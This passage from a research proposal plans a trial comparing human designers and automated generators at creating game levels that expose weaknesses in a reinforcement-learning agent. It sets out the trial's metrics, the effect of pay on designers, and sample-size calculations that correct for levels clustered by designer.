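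New players would then attempt the levels under the same conditions as the agent. The researchers would compare only levels that took people about the same time to solve, so that no group could do well just by making long or confusing ones. Delfosse and colleagues had people play their altered Atari games for a similar reason.

The trial would measure four things:

- **Distinct weaknesses per unit of cost.** Judges who don't know where a level came from would group the failures by suspected cause. They would then change only that cause and check whether the agent succeeds. Kiela and colleagues let writers explain why they think a model was fooled, and designers could suggest causes in the same way.
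- **The share of each group's weaknesses that every other group also finds.** For each weakness, the researchers would search all the failures, including those that nobody had examined. This would separate weaknesses that a generator never exposed from those it exposed without anyone noticing.
- **Transfer to new agents.** The researchers would train new agents with different random seeds, and some with a different network, and test them for the same weaknesses.
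- **Improvement after retraining.** One copy of the agent would train on each group's levels, with equal computing time.

Sygkounas and colleagues did not average results across runs of their system, because each run had produced different environments. So that results can be compared in the trial, every retrained copy would be tested on the same unused levels from all five groups and on the representative set. The unused human-made levels should come from designers whose work was not in the training set.

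Pay could affect the results too. Nie and colleagues found that non-experts with suitable incentives were "remarkably creative" at finding weaknesses. But *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* reports that writers become discouraged when their questions fail to fool a strong model and they can't tell why. People might also give up after watching a strong agent solve level after level, so both human groups should receive good base pay.

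### How many levels the trial needs

Suppose the agent really fails on 50% of the levels from people who see it and 30% of those from people who don't. The number of levels needed per group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). With rates of 0.5 and 0.3, n is 93.

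Testing all ten pairs of the five groups with a strict correction for multiple comparisons would raise the required sample size to 159 per group. The researchers could avoid this by deciding in advance that the main comparison is between the two human groups.

The formula also assumes that the levels are independent, but one designer's levels may resemble each other. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI feedback on code, gives the standard correction for repeated measurements, which is to multiply n by

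1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m would be the number of levels per designer, and ρ would be the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between designers. If each designer draws ten levels and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and each human group needs 177 levels, which takes 18 designers. If ρ is 0.3, each group needs 345 levels and 35 designers.

Asking a few people for more levels doesn't solve the problem. If ρ is 0.1, 93 levels by one designer provide only about as much information as nine independent levels. One designer's levels can never provide more information than ten independent ones, however many they draw, so each group needs at least ten people. A pilot study could estimate ρ beforehand. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises sampling related questions as whole groups, so the pilot should include complete sets of levels from several designers.

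These numbers are for comparing failure rates. Comparing which weaknesses each group finds may take more levels, because a group can miss a rare one by chance. If each of a group's levels has a 2% chance of exposing a weakness, 93 independent levels have a 15% chance of missing it. A weakness that one group found and another missed is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them, unless a repeat of the trial gives the same result.

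Checking would probably take longer than designing. With 180 levels per group, the two human groups would spend about 29 hours designing. If three new players each spent two minutes on every level from all five groups, they would need 90 hours in total. Checking is also part of the reason adversarial examples cost more in natural language inference, where Kiela and colleagues put the cost at about $1.00 per example, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for ordinary ones.
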